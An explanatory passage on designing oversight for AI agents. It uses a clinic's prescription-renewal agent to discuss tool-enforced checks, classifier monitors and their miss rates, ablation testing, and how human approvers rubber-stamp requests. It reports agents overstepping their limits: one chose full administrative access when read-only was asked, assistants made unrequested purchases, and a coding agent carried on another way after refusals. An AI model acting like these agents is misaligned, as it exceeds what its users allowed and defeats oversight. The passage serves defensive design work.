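The clinic could hide the potassium result from the agent. The renewal tool would look up the result with its own credentials and refuse the renewal if the level was high or nobody had tested it recently. It would return only a message that the renewal needed a doctor. This protects the patient even if the agent misreads a record or follows planted instructions, because the tool's ordinary code makes the decision.

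For coding agents, checks of this kind also work better than written rules. The ContextCov system turns the rules in an instruction file into checks that run outside the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance when these checks were used, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

A refusal still reveals something about the patient. If the tool refuses only for high potassium, anyone who controls the agent can request renewals for many patients and learn which of them have high potassium. The tool can give the same general message for several kinds of problem, but then the agent can tell the doctor less.

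More seriously, the tool checks only for dangers its author foresaw. Suppose a patient's potassium was normal three weeks ago, but she writes in her request that she has been vomiting for three days and can barely drink. Dehydration can make these tablets dangerous for her kidneys and raise her potassium. The tool finds a recent normal result and allows the renewal, although a pharmacist who read her message would stop it.

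An agent told only to leave safety to the tool might not stop. The clinic could add to its instructions that these tablets can raise potassium, especially in patients with kidney problems or dehydration. This contains no private data and gives the agent a reason to connect the vomiting with the tablets. A check can replace a patient's result, but the agent still benefits from knowing why the check exists.

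Enforcement alone is reasonable when the clinic can state the rule exactly, the tool can reliably get the fact, and a wrongly refused request goes to a doctor. It suits a maximum dose better than a judgment about whether a patient sounds unwell.

A model can also check an agent's actions, including some that no rule covers. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The auto mode classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. But such a checker makes mistakes that ordinary code wouldn't. Anthropic initially reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might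 treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Removing and restoring one feature at a time

A designer can test whether a fact, rule or tool matters by removing it. The designer first runs the agent on past requests for which doctors with full access have already decided the right action, then removes one item, runs the agent again and notes which decisions change. Next, the designer restores the item and runs the agent once more. If the original decisions return, the item's absence probably caused the change; otherwise, the change may have been random.

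*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) similarly tests whether an agent still needs the fixes for past mistakes. Three AI tools edited the same collection of personal documents every day, and a log recorded 118 failures. The study replayed five of these failures with and without the rule or check added afterward, three times each. With the current model, the agent completed four of the five tasks. In three of those, the failure didn't happen even without the fix. The fourth failure, an outdated count in the documentation, returned when its automatic check was removed, but the check caught it every time when it was in place.

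The test is worth repeating whenever the model changes, since people rarely delete old instructions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 code repositories in which instruction files grew by an average of 226% over their lifetimes. But three clean runs are weak evidence that a rule is useless, because a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of not appearing in any of the three.

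The clinic also can't draw its test cases at random, because so few requests are dangerous. Suppose it collects 100 dangerous requests and 100 safe ones. The invented results below count the harms that a feature prevents and its false denials. The last column converts them to 1,000 ordinary requests, five of them dangerous. As before, a dangerous renewal counts as 100 units of loss and a referral as 1, and every blocked request goes to a doctor.

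| Version of the system | Dangerous requests renewed, out of 100 | Safe renewals blocked, out of 100 | Cost per 1,000 ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 2 | 3 | 45 |
| Without the potassium flag | 60 | 3 | 332 |
| Without the appointment history | 2 | 3 | 45 |
| With a stricter check that requires a test from the past month | 1 | 40 | 408 |

The flag is clearly worth keeping, and the clinic can probably remove the agent's access to the appointment history. The stricter check allows the fewest dangerous renewals, but in ordinary use it would be worse overall than having no flag, because it would send doctors about 7,400 extra requests for each harm it prevented.

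Removing features one at a time can miss those that duplicate each other. If the potassium flag and a nurse's note both report the high result, removing only one changes nothing, and the designer may conclude that neither is necessary. The designer should also remove related features together. The test also needs enough cases. Khatri estimated that detecting a 10-point difference in success between ways of supplying instructions would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

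The method works by deleting listed features, so it can't find one that nobody listed. If neither the agent's context nor the test cases mention hospital letters, the agent can get a perfect score while renewing tablets that the hospital has stopped. To look for missing features, the clinic can use a protected test copy to give the agent one type of record it normally can't see at a time, and check whether its decisions change. It can also have a pharmacist review a random sample of completed renewals with the whole chart open. Both checks can turn up facts missing from the designer's list, but not facts that were never recorded, such as a salt substitute the patient never mentioned to anyone.

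### What the approver sees

Several steps of the procedure end with a person's approval. The approver also has a restricted view, although designers often treat the approval as the final safeguard. A doctor may have permission to open every record in the clinic and still decide from the two lines on the approval screen.

The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's description of auto mode, and by August 2026 the company put it at 97%. An experiment gives better evidence of how carefully people check commands. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

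The gap is too large to ignore, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real work. The comparison also comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People scrutinize some requests more than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably disagreements about how to do the work, unrelated to danger. But a plan shows the purpose of an action and what comes after it, which a single command may not.

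In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. About three quarters paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some code expected to read none of it.

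The survey also shows how approvers might treat a request for the potassium result. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These preferences conflict here because the agent needs only read access, but a blood test is sensitive data. A flag would avoid part of that conflict.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action themselves blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Those who first wrote a standing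 rule for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, blocked about 40%.

People chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules seldom determined whether an action was allowed. People then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. Of 148 overreaching actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since an assistant can offer something useful that nobody requested. The categories were also broad. A rule against spending money would have blocked both the lounge pass and the airport ride the user had asked for. The clinic can write narrower rules, such as requiring a doctor's decision for certain tablets when the potassium flag is high.

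It can also design a better approval screen. Joshi recommends showing the harness's own warning before anything the agent wrote, because a model can describe a dangerous action calmly. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether someone can undo the action, and how. For a risky renewal, the doctor's screen should start with the potassium result and its date, followed by the drug and the number of tablets the patient has left. It should also show that the clinic can cancel the renewal until the pharmacy hands over the tablets. If the screen showed only the agent's summary, "stable patient, routine renewal", the doctor would miss information the system already has.

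The doctor's answer can also reach the agent incomplete. One interviewee in the study refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. At the clinic, an agent that receives only "denied" might reasonably try a one-month renewal instead of a three-month one. The screen should let the doctor choose between "not this amount" and "no more of these tablets until I have seen her".
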